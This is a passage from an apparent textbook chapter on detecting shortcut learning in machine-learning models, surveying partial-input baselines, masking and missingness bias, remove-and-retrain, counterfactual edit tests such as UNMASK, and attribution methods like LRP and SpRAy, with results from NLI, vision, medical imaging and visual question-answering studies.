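A developer can mask part of each test input to see what an existing model can do with the remainder. The developer can also mask the same part of the training inputs and train a new model on them. This new model is called a partial-input baseline, and it shows whether the remainder contains a cue that some model could learn.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and covered each object with copies of the surrounding background. They also pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class.

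| Images used for training | Accuracy on backgrounds alone | Fall with a background from a random class |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds alone | About 40–50% | – |
| Complete photographs of the nine classes | 41.5–45.7% | 12.6–22.0 points |
| All of ImageNet | 11.9–20.7% | 6.0–13.6 points |

Random guessing among nine classes gives 11.1% accuracy. The networks trained on backgrounds alone did better, so the backgrounds contain a cue, and the networks trained on complete photographs of the nine classes had learned to use it. Networks trained on all of ImageNet relied on it much less. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the larger dataset or its finer classes explained this difference, found no evidence for either, and left the question open.

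A model that scores poorly when it sees only part of an input may still use that part when the input is complete. EfficientNet-B0, one of the ImageNet networks, classified only 11.9% of images correctly from their backgrounds alone, barely better than guessing. Yet its accuracy also fell by 11.9 points when objects appeared on backgrounds from random classes.

Newer networks can also use backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on images with the object removed, and every one scored above chance.

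### Judging a sentence pair from one sentence

The best-known partial-input baselines come from language inference, the task in SNLI and MultiNLI. A "hypothesis-only" classifier receives only the second sentence of each pair, called the hypothesis, and should do no better than always giving the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the second sentence of each example. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where the most common label accounts for 34.3% of examples. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, and the most common label accounts for about 35%.

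Word counts showed where the cues came from. To write a sentence that followed from the given one, crowd workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might or might not be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which also made it longer. Their contradictions often contained negations and words such as "sleeping". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their sample answers mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

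In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural network on ten datasets. It clearly beat the most common label on six of them. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Origin of the second sentences | Second sentence only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
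| MultiNLI (validation data) | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates applied to an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| ADD-1 | First sentence with one adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The last row shows why the comparison should be with the most common label. The network scored 85.3% by giving every pair the same label, so the score is not evidence of a cue, even though it is well above the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

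On SPR, the network beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that saw both sentences. One sentence in the dataset states that a judge was aware of a dismissal. A person could guess this is true without reading the other sentence, because judges usually know what happens in their courts. Poliak and colleagues accept that such world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, and a partial-input baseline can't separate it from accidents of data collection.

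### What a successful baseline leaves open

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split each test set into "easy" examples, which it got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the second sentence.

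The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion. A model that uses both sentences properly will also get most of the easy examples right, so its success there doesn't show how it reached the answers. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether NLI models ignore context. They trained two RoBERTa models on SNLI, one that saw only the second sentence and scored 70%, and one that saw both sentences and scored 91%. They then chose examples that a model could get right by using surface cues, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one example, the first sentence has a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second contradicts it by having her ride the ox in a desert. Changing the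 first sentence so that she rides the ox in the Sahara makes the second sentence follow from it.

As with contrast sets, a model that used only the unedited part would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The RoBERTa model given both sentences was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% of the time for the sixth, from "neither" to "follows". Its average was about 73%, compared with 16% for a simple model that counted words and phrases in both sentences.

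RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the first sentence, although its training data would have let it get 70% without doing so. But 73% is well below 91%, so either it still relied on the cues in some cases or the edited examples were harder. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets, and found that some models given the full input do rely on the partial cue, to a degree that depends on the task and the data.

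Equal scores with full and partial inputs don't prove that a model relies on a shortcut either. The examples in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) were designed to be difficult for existing models. In the second round of collection, a RoBERTa model given both sentences scored 43.3%, and one given only the second sentence scored 42.6%. The first model had learned something useful from its training data, since it scored about 86% on MultiNLI, but the new examples were apparently too difficult for it.

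Two models can also have the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Suppose a partial-input model and a full-input model each get 60 of 100 questions right, with only 40 in common. The full input then helped on 20 questions and hurt on 20. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which a model must work out why an AI agent failed, therefore reports losses as well as gains.

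### What a failed baseline misses

A partial-input baseline that does no better than guessing shows only that this model found no cue in this part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which the label is easy to read from the two parts together but invisible in either one. They put one code word in each sentence:

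| | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the first sentence | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| C in the first sentence | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E in the first sentence | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word occurs once with each label, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. A model given both code words can memorise the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding the sentences. The clinic and the camera flash that together predicted every diagnosis were the same type of cue.

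Feng and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. A version that also saw the last noun of the first sentence scored 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples that the first version got wrong.

In one of these examples, the added word is "camera" and the second sentence is about a boy crying. The model answered "contradiction" because the most similar training examples with "camera" described smiling children. Feng and colleagues consider this an accident of the dataset, since one noun shouldn't determine the answer. It could also be a reasonable guess about people having their picture taken. A test using only the second sentence would not have detected this pattern.

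### When the hole becomes a cue

Removing a sentence is simple, but an image network needs a value for every pixel. Developers usually fill the removed part with black or grey, and the network may then react to the fill colour. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs. When half of each image was blacked out, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look like a pattern of black squares.

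Removing parts of an image can itself distort a network's predictions, an effect called missingness bias. In one experiment, a network's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions had little to do with the original content. A developer who saw accuracy fall sharply after masking the background might therefore wrongly conclude that the network depended on the background.

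Vision transformers can avoid this problem. They process an image as a list of patches, so a developer can delete some patches instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the model usually kept its answer or chose a related one. Training a ResNet with random squares missing also reduced the bias. A later paper, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), leaves the model unchanged and applies a simple linear correction to its output scores.

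Researchers can also retrain the model on inputs with the same parts missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed this to check methods that rank pixels by their importance to a model. The procedure, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks and measures how far accuracy falls.

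A control experiment that deleted pixels at random shows how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50 trained on complete images had 0.5% accuracy when tested on images with 90% of the pixels removed. Networks trained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for complete images. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

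Retraining produces a different model, however. If two parts of an image carry the same information, the original network may use one and the retrained network the other. The 63.5% therefore measures what a network can learn from the remaining pixels, not which pixels the original network used.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) explains another flaw in remove-and-retrain with a simple case. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the mask covers the object, a new network can learn to infer the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

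They describe the problem in terms of mutual information, the measure behind G-AUDIT's scores, written I here. Let C be the label, M the shape and position of the mask, and x′ the masked image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the masked image contains about the label, which limits the accuracy a new network can reach. On the right, the first term is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is the quantity the experimenter wants to measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. When the holes are filled with black, this last term is zero because the mask is visible in the image, so all the information in the mask counts towards the score.

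The same thing can happen when a developer cuts the birds out of photographs. A duck-shaped hole still shows that the photograph contained a duck. A rectangular hole hides the bird's outline but not its size or position. Rong and colleagues fill the hole with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels plus some noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this remedy works only for images.

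### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of masking on medical images. They made five versions of each dataset: complete images, images with only the relevant organ, images with everything except the organ, and versions of the last two that used a rectangle instead of the organ's exact outline. They trained networks on each version and tested each network on all five.

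The chest X-ray dataset contained 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for five conditions. Networks trained and tested on images with a rectangular area containing the lungs removed still did well, and their lowest AUROC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth, and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks used more information than those three variables provide.

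Networks trained on complete images also did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs, for all five conditions. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because these networks could have learned from the lungs during training. Missingness bias may explain part of the poor performance on lungs alone, since those images are mostly black. But it can't easily explain why the networks still ranked patients well when the lungs were missing.

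Some of the remaining signal may be legitimate. Fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask, and an enlarged heart is visible between the lungs unless the rectangle covers it. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks step by step. For most conditions, the largest drop in AUROC came only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, AUROC stayed above 0.5 until the mask covered the whole image.

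The second task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors look at the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Here the scores looked much more reassuring:

| Images used for training and testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
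| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks did little better than guessing, which suggests that the rest of the image held no strong cue. But this test can't detect a shortcut inside the disc. Disc size could be one such shortcut, since doctors don't consider it a sign of glaucoma on its own.

To check whether the networks relied on disc size, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma, but not both. For the networks trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement raised AUROC to 1.0. These networks apparently used the size of the visible area to predict the disease. However, a larger opening also shows a ring of retina that was absent from their training images, so the result suggests that they rely on disc size but doesn't prove it.

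### Answering questions about pictures without the pictures

For models that answer questions about images, the usual ablation is a blind test, which withholds the image and keeps the question. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models this way on six widely used benchmarks, and they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share they kept was among the highest on medical benchmarks.

Such percentages should also be compared with random guessing. With four answer options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a model that scores 60% with images would keep 42% of its accuracy by guessing without them. The 70–80% is still far above that, but it doesn't mean the models could work out the answers to three-quarters of the questions.

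In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Without images, five current models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects. The researchers discarded every question that the five models answered correctly more than half the time without the image, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. This removed 40.7% of the collection.

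Counts of questions that at least one model answers correctly are harder to interpret. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models was right without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. Adding models can only raise that figure. If every question had four options, at least one of five random guessers would be right 76% of the time. Many of these questions have no options, so the chance baseline is lower. GPT-5.5 also gave no answer in 79% of its attempts without the image, which may have lowered the count.

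Some visual questions are hard to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) includes questions on which open models scored 40–69% with the image and only 5–9% without it.

But a low score on a blind test doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA got 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions right with the images and 50% without them, when it answered "no" every time. The lower score therefore shows how this model reacts to a missing image, and gives no information about cues in the questions. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise the related problem that a diagnosis based only on models' answers depends on which models the researchers chose.

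### The Test-set Stress-Test

A blind test measures what a model can already answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, wanted to know how much a model could learn from patterns in the questions themselves. Many benchmarks have no training set, so they train on the test set. Their Test-set Stress-Test works like this:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the questions, answer options and correct answers.
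2. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts, or folds.
3. Train Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images, on four of the folds.
4. Score it on the fifth fold, then repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.
5. Average the scores, and subtract what the same model scored before this training (its zero-shot score).

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. No model is scored on a question it trained on, so a gain can't come from memorising individual answers. The subtraction keeps the model's prior knowledge from counting towards the gain.

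| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, and CV-Bench both generate questions from templates, so their answers follow patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer 60 times out of 64.

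The pattern was reversed on MMMU, where Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other questions but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from pretraining. This limits repairs, because a designer can balance the answers to template questions but can't remove a model's knowledge of university chemistry.

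The small loss on MMMU also depends on the scoring. Counting how often the model's preferred option is correct gives a 5.4-point gain instead of a 0.7-point loss. A small gain is only a lower limit, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

A blind test alone would have made MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally sound, because the model scored about the same on both before the extra training (24.2 and 25.5). Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

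Random folds can leak information between training and test data because several questions may concern the same scene, just as random splits of X-rays can when several images come from the same patient. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in one fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Models can learn these patterns without seeing the test set. The researchers used the VSI-Bench templates to write 10,000 questions about other scenes and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them, this time with the videos. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without. The gain without video shows that most of the improvement could have come from the patterns, though it doesn't prove that the model used them when it had the video, for the reason Srikanth and Rudinger gave. A developer who looked only at the score with video would have thought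 the model had become much better at understanding space.

### Pruning a benchmark

The Stress-Test also scores each question, so a designer can find the questions that are easiest to answer from text. Brown and colleagues remove them with an algorithm called Iterative Bias Pruning. It scores all the questions, removes a batch with the highest scores, then repeats the training and scoring on the rest. It stops after removing a set number of questions or when no remaining score is above a threshold.

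The repeated scoring is necessary because removing examples creates new patterns. Gururangan and colleagues give an example from SNLI, where "no" is a sign of contradiction. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is not contradiction.

Removing questions that are easy to answer blind will lower the blind score almost by definition. The researchers therefore also measured the gap between a model's scores with and without video, and compared each method with removing the same number of questions at random. These are the results for the LLaVA-Video model trained on the template questions, with 54% of VSI-Bench removed:

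| Method of removal | Gap between scores with and without video |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 12.4 points |
| Random removal | 12.2–12.4 points |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 14.1–14.7 points |
| Hand-written filters | 16.7 points |

The algorithm did better than chance, but hand-written rules did better still. One rule removed questions about an object's size when the answer was close to the average for that type of object. The published benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, uses these rules instead of the algorithm. The model scores 32.0 without video on this benchmark, down from 44.7 on the original, and 48.7 with video, down from 57.1.

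The new benchmark has its own weaknesses. It contains 2,362 of the original 5,130 questions, and the mix of question types is different because the rules removed 2.3% of one type and 85.7% of another. The gap widened substantially for only two of seven models, the two with the highest blind scores. Brown and colleagues also didn't repeat the Stress-Test on the pruned set, so the set may contain new patterns.

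On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little to remove, pruning 100 questions changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random, repeated a thousand times, gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the change could easily be due to chance.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, applied similar tests to benchmarks that check whether a model declines to answer when the image lacks the necessary information. They trained small classifiers on either the text or the image and scored them on held-out folds. On one benchmark, MM-UPD, a classifier given only the text correctly predicted 90% of the time whether a question was answerable. Another, TUBench, made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier given only the images identified these tables with more than 99% accuracy.

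He and Chen then built a new benchmark and discarded the questions that a text-only classifier could predict. On the remaining questions, text-only classifiers scored 48.2% and image-only classifiers scored 47.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The text-only score is weak evidence that the benchmark has no shortcuts, because they had selected the questions to defeat that type of classifier. The image-only score is more informative because they hadn't filtered for it, but neither type of classifier could detect a cue that requires the text and the image together.

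## Testing whether the model uses a suspected attribute

Screening, shifted tests and input ablations can all lead a developer to suspect a particular attribute, such as a hospital's mark or the word "never". To find out whether a model uses it, the developer has to keep three claims apart:

1. The attribute predicts the label in the data.
2. The model encodes the attribute, so someone could work out its value from the model's activations.
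3. The model's answer depends on the attribute, so changing only the attribute would change the answer.

Screening the dataset can establish the first claim and a probe can establish the second, but neither claim implies the third. A network trained to detect fluid in chest X-rays may encode the patient's age, because age changes how bones look, without using age to make the diagnosis. The third claim is about what would happen if the attribute were different, so testing it requires an intervention on the input, the model's activations or its training.

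Methods that look for traces of an attribute in embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces for each image, can report traces that aren't there. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 13 of these methods. On artificial embeddings with no trace of the attribute, three of the methods reported one every time. For seven networks applied to chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, three to five of the remaining ten did.

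### Measuring the effect of an edit

Counterfactual edits test the third claim directly. Over n edited examples, the effect is the mean change in the probability of the label that the attribute suggests:

effect = (1/n) Σ [p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)]

Suppose "never" is a suspected cue for the label "contradiction". If a model gives that label a probability of 0.80 for the original sentence pair and 0.65 for a version without "never", the change is −15 percentage points. An average change well below zero across sentence pairs means that the cue was raising the probability the model gave to "contradiction".

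Each example serves as its own comparison, so differences in difficulty between examples don't affect the result. A paired t-test then checks whether chance could explain the average:

t = mean change / (standard deviation of the changes / √n)

### From candidate cues to confirmed ones

UNMASK, the pipeline that Ravuru and Srivastava used on MultiNLI, automates the whole path from the first claim to the third:

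1. **Candidate rules.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a true-or-false rule that a computer can run, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". This produced 625 candidates. Correcting faulty rules and merging similar ones left 172.
2. **Replication.** The pipeline tests each rule against each label on 70% of the pairs, then repeats the test on the other 30%. The association must be statistically significant both times, and the odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the cue as without it. From the rules that pass, the pipeline keeps the ten with the best scores.
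3. **Screening on counter-examples.** Among pairs where the cue is present but its suggested label is wrong, the pipeline checks whether the model still gives that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
4. **Checked edits.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue. The rule checks that the cue has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label hasn't changed. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
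5. **Paired test.** The pipeline counts a cue as used if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

All ten cues passed the screening on counter-examples for both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then gave the result mentioned earlier, nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and it was the same for all three random seeds. These are six of the ten, with the changes measured in BERT:

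| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean change | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| An absolute word in each sentence, only one of them negative | Contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 points | BERT |
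| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Word overlap had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect. It is also far more common. The overlap rule in the first row holds for 88.5% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, while the rule in the last row holds for only 1% of the contradictions.

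The result for the last cue, the earlier example of a strong correlation that neither model relied on, is weak evidence that BERT ignores it. Removing this cue changed BERT's predictions slightly more than removing the "and" or "but" cue, which passed the significance test. But only 27 edited pairs were available for the last cue, giving t = −1.64 and a p-value of 0.11. With the same effect relative to its variation, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass. Ravuru and Srivastava regard the result as consistent with a model that ignores the cue, but a model that uses the cue could also produce it.

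### When the test finds nothing, and when it finds too much

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The surviving rules were lists of sentiment words such as "terrible" or "superb", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Five rules in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them in BERT. The mean change was only −0.26 points in SST-2 and −0.67 points in IMDB. This part of the study used a single random seed.

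BERT may still use sentiment words despite this result. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so the remaining text or the replacement must still express a negative opinion. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so most contain plenty of other evidence. The test shows that BERT does not depend on these particular words, which is the right result for a model that judges the whole review.

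Results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, were the opposite. Edits confirmed all ten cues in both models, and BERT's toxicity score fell by 24 to 67 points. Six of the rules matched words naming groups such as Muslims, Black people or gay people. The largest fall came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are arguably legitimate evidence of toxicity. The edits show that the model's output depends on the attribute, but the developer still has to decide whether the attribute is spurious.

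When a comment contained several cues, the edit removed them together, and the whole change counted toward each cue's measured effect. In a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT (p = 0.068).

Only cues that someone can write as a rule can enter the pipeline at all. This excludes many shortcuts based on topic or style.

### How a faulty edit misleads

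If an edit accidentally changes the correct label, a perfect model will change its answer too. Suppose 10% of the edits meant to preserve a contradiction remove it. A confident, perfectly accurate model would lower its probability of contradiction from 1 to 0 on those pairs. The mean effect would be −10 points, larger in magnitude than several of the effects in BERT, even though the model used no shortcut.

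A person checked 50 of the accepted sentence-pair edits and found that 45 kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as replacing "never" with "rarely", so a good model might become less confident without changing its answer. The bias is therefore probably smaller than 10 points, but it may still matter for cues that involve negation.

Testing the same edits on two models helps check whether the edits were faulty. For the three cues confirmed only in BERT, RoBERTa's predictions changed by less than 3 points. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so edits that had actually removed many contradictions should have affected it too. Faulty edits therefore probably don't explain BERT's apparent reliance on these cues. The comparison doesn't help with the simple negation cue, because removing it affected both models.

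Faulty edits can also hide a shortcut. In one example, an edit replaces the second sentence's claim that no one knows how to build in the pagoda style with the claim that temples "cannot" have this form. The negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed. Because the edited sentence still contains a negation, the prediction of a model that relied on negation in general might barely change.

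Besides checking the labels by hand, a developer can make control edits that change about as much text as the edits that alter the cue, but leave the cue in place. If the control edits change the prediction just as much, the model is reacting to the rewriting.

When the model's input is a photograph, testers can sometimes change the suspected attribute on the object itself. For the ink marks mentioned earlier as a possible leak of doctors' judgment, someone can photograph a mole, draw on the skin beside it with a surgical pen and photograph it again, without changing the correct diagnosis. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) studied how such violet markings affected a commercial network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019)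 reports that the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles that it correctly cleared.

### Attribution maps and the horse pictures

A developer must suspect an attribute before editing inputs to test it. Attribution maps are meant to help find attributes to test by scoring how much each part of an input contributes to the model's answer. For images, the scores form a heatmap.

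One method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the model's output and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

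Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to two classifiers of everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. Both were accurate on horses. The heatmaps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the other, an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, often highlighted a small copyright tag in the corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag.

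The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the heatmap to choose what to test, and these edits provided the evidence that the Fisher vector model depended on the tag.

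Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair is and group the similar ones.
4. Show a person examples from each group.

The third step uses spectral clustering. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how to put the similarities into a matrix S, divide each row by its total, and compute the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of row totals. If the heatmaps formed k groups with no similarity between the groups, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. With real data, a jump after the k smallest eigenvalues suggests k groups.

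SpRAy showed that the Fisher vector model recognised horse pictures in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

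SpRAy can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut changes the heatmaps and enough of them are similar to form a group. Delzer and Bender found that it worked poorly with complex features and very small minority groups. A colour cast over the whole picture, for example, covers the same pixels as the object. Grouping relevance scores from a deeper layer can separate features that overlap in this way, but a person can't read those scores as a picture.

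### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models whose shortcuts they knew. They trained the models on X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

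To check whether a model relied on the added signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had not assigned to the class being tested, then measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. They described a model as relying on the signal if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

For images with the tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The score is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for heatmaps based on the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel:

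| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and on the dog pictures slightly more. So a bright patch over a tag is poor evidence of a shortcut. None of the four heatmap methods reliably showed that a model relied on the blurred background.

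Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that needs examples of a concept chosen by the user. Someone who doesn't suspect a tag would therefore not think to test for it. TCAV finds the direction in the activations that separates images with the concept from images without it, then measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it had trouble detecting reliance on the blur.

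To see how useful explanations are in practice, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend dog classifiers for use. Some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Model with a shortcut, no warning | Model with a shortcut, warning |
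|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, heatmaps and TCAV scores made them somewhat more doubtful about the model with a shortcut, but not enough to reject it. Its median rating fell below the middle of the scale only among people who had both a warning and TCAV scores.

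The heatmap scores for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. The researchers compared heatmaps from models with and without the shortcut on images that lacked the signal, and reasoned that a user would get no warning if the heatmaps were similar. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the heatmaps differed. But a developer usually has no shortcut-free model to compare against, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

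This also helps reconcile the study with the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined images that contained the tag, and SpRAy compared all the heatmaps for a class. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts should do the same with many images collected the same way as the training data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

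### Turning explanations into words

A more recent pipeline, presented in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026), uses language models to make the comparison across examples for sound classifiers. The researchers silenced or added noise to parts of each recording to find the tenth that mattered most to the classifier, and kept only that part. Six audio-language models then described it. Another language model extracted recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings per class, and the pipeline kept each concept that at least three of the audio-language models supported.

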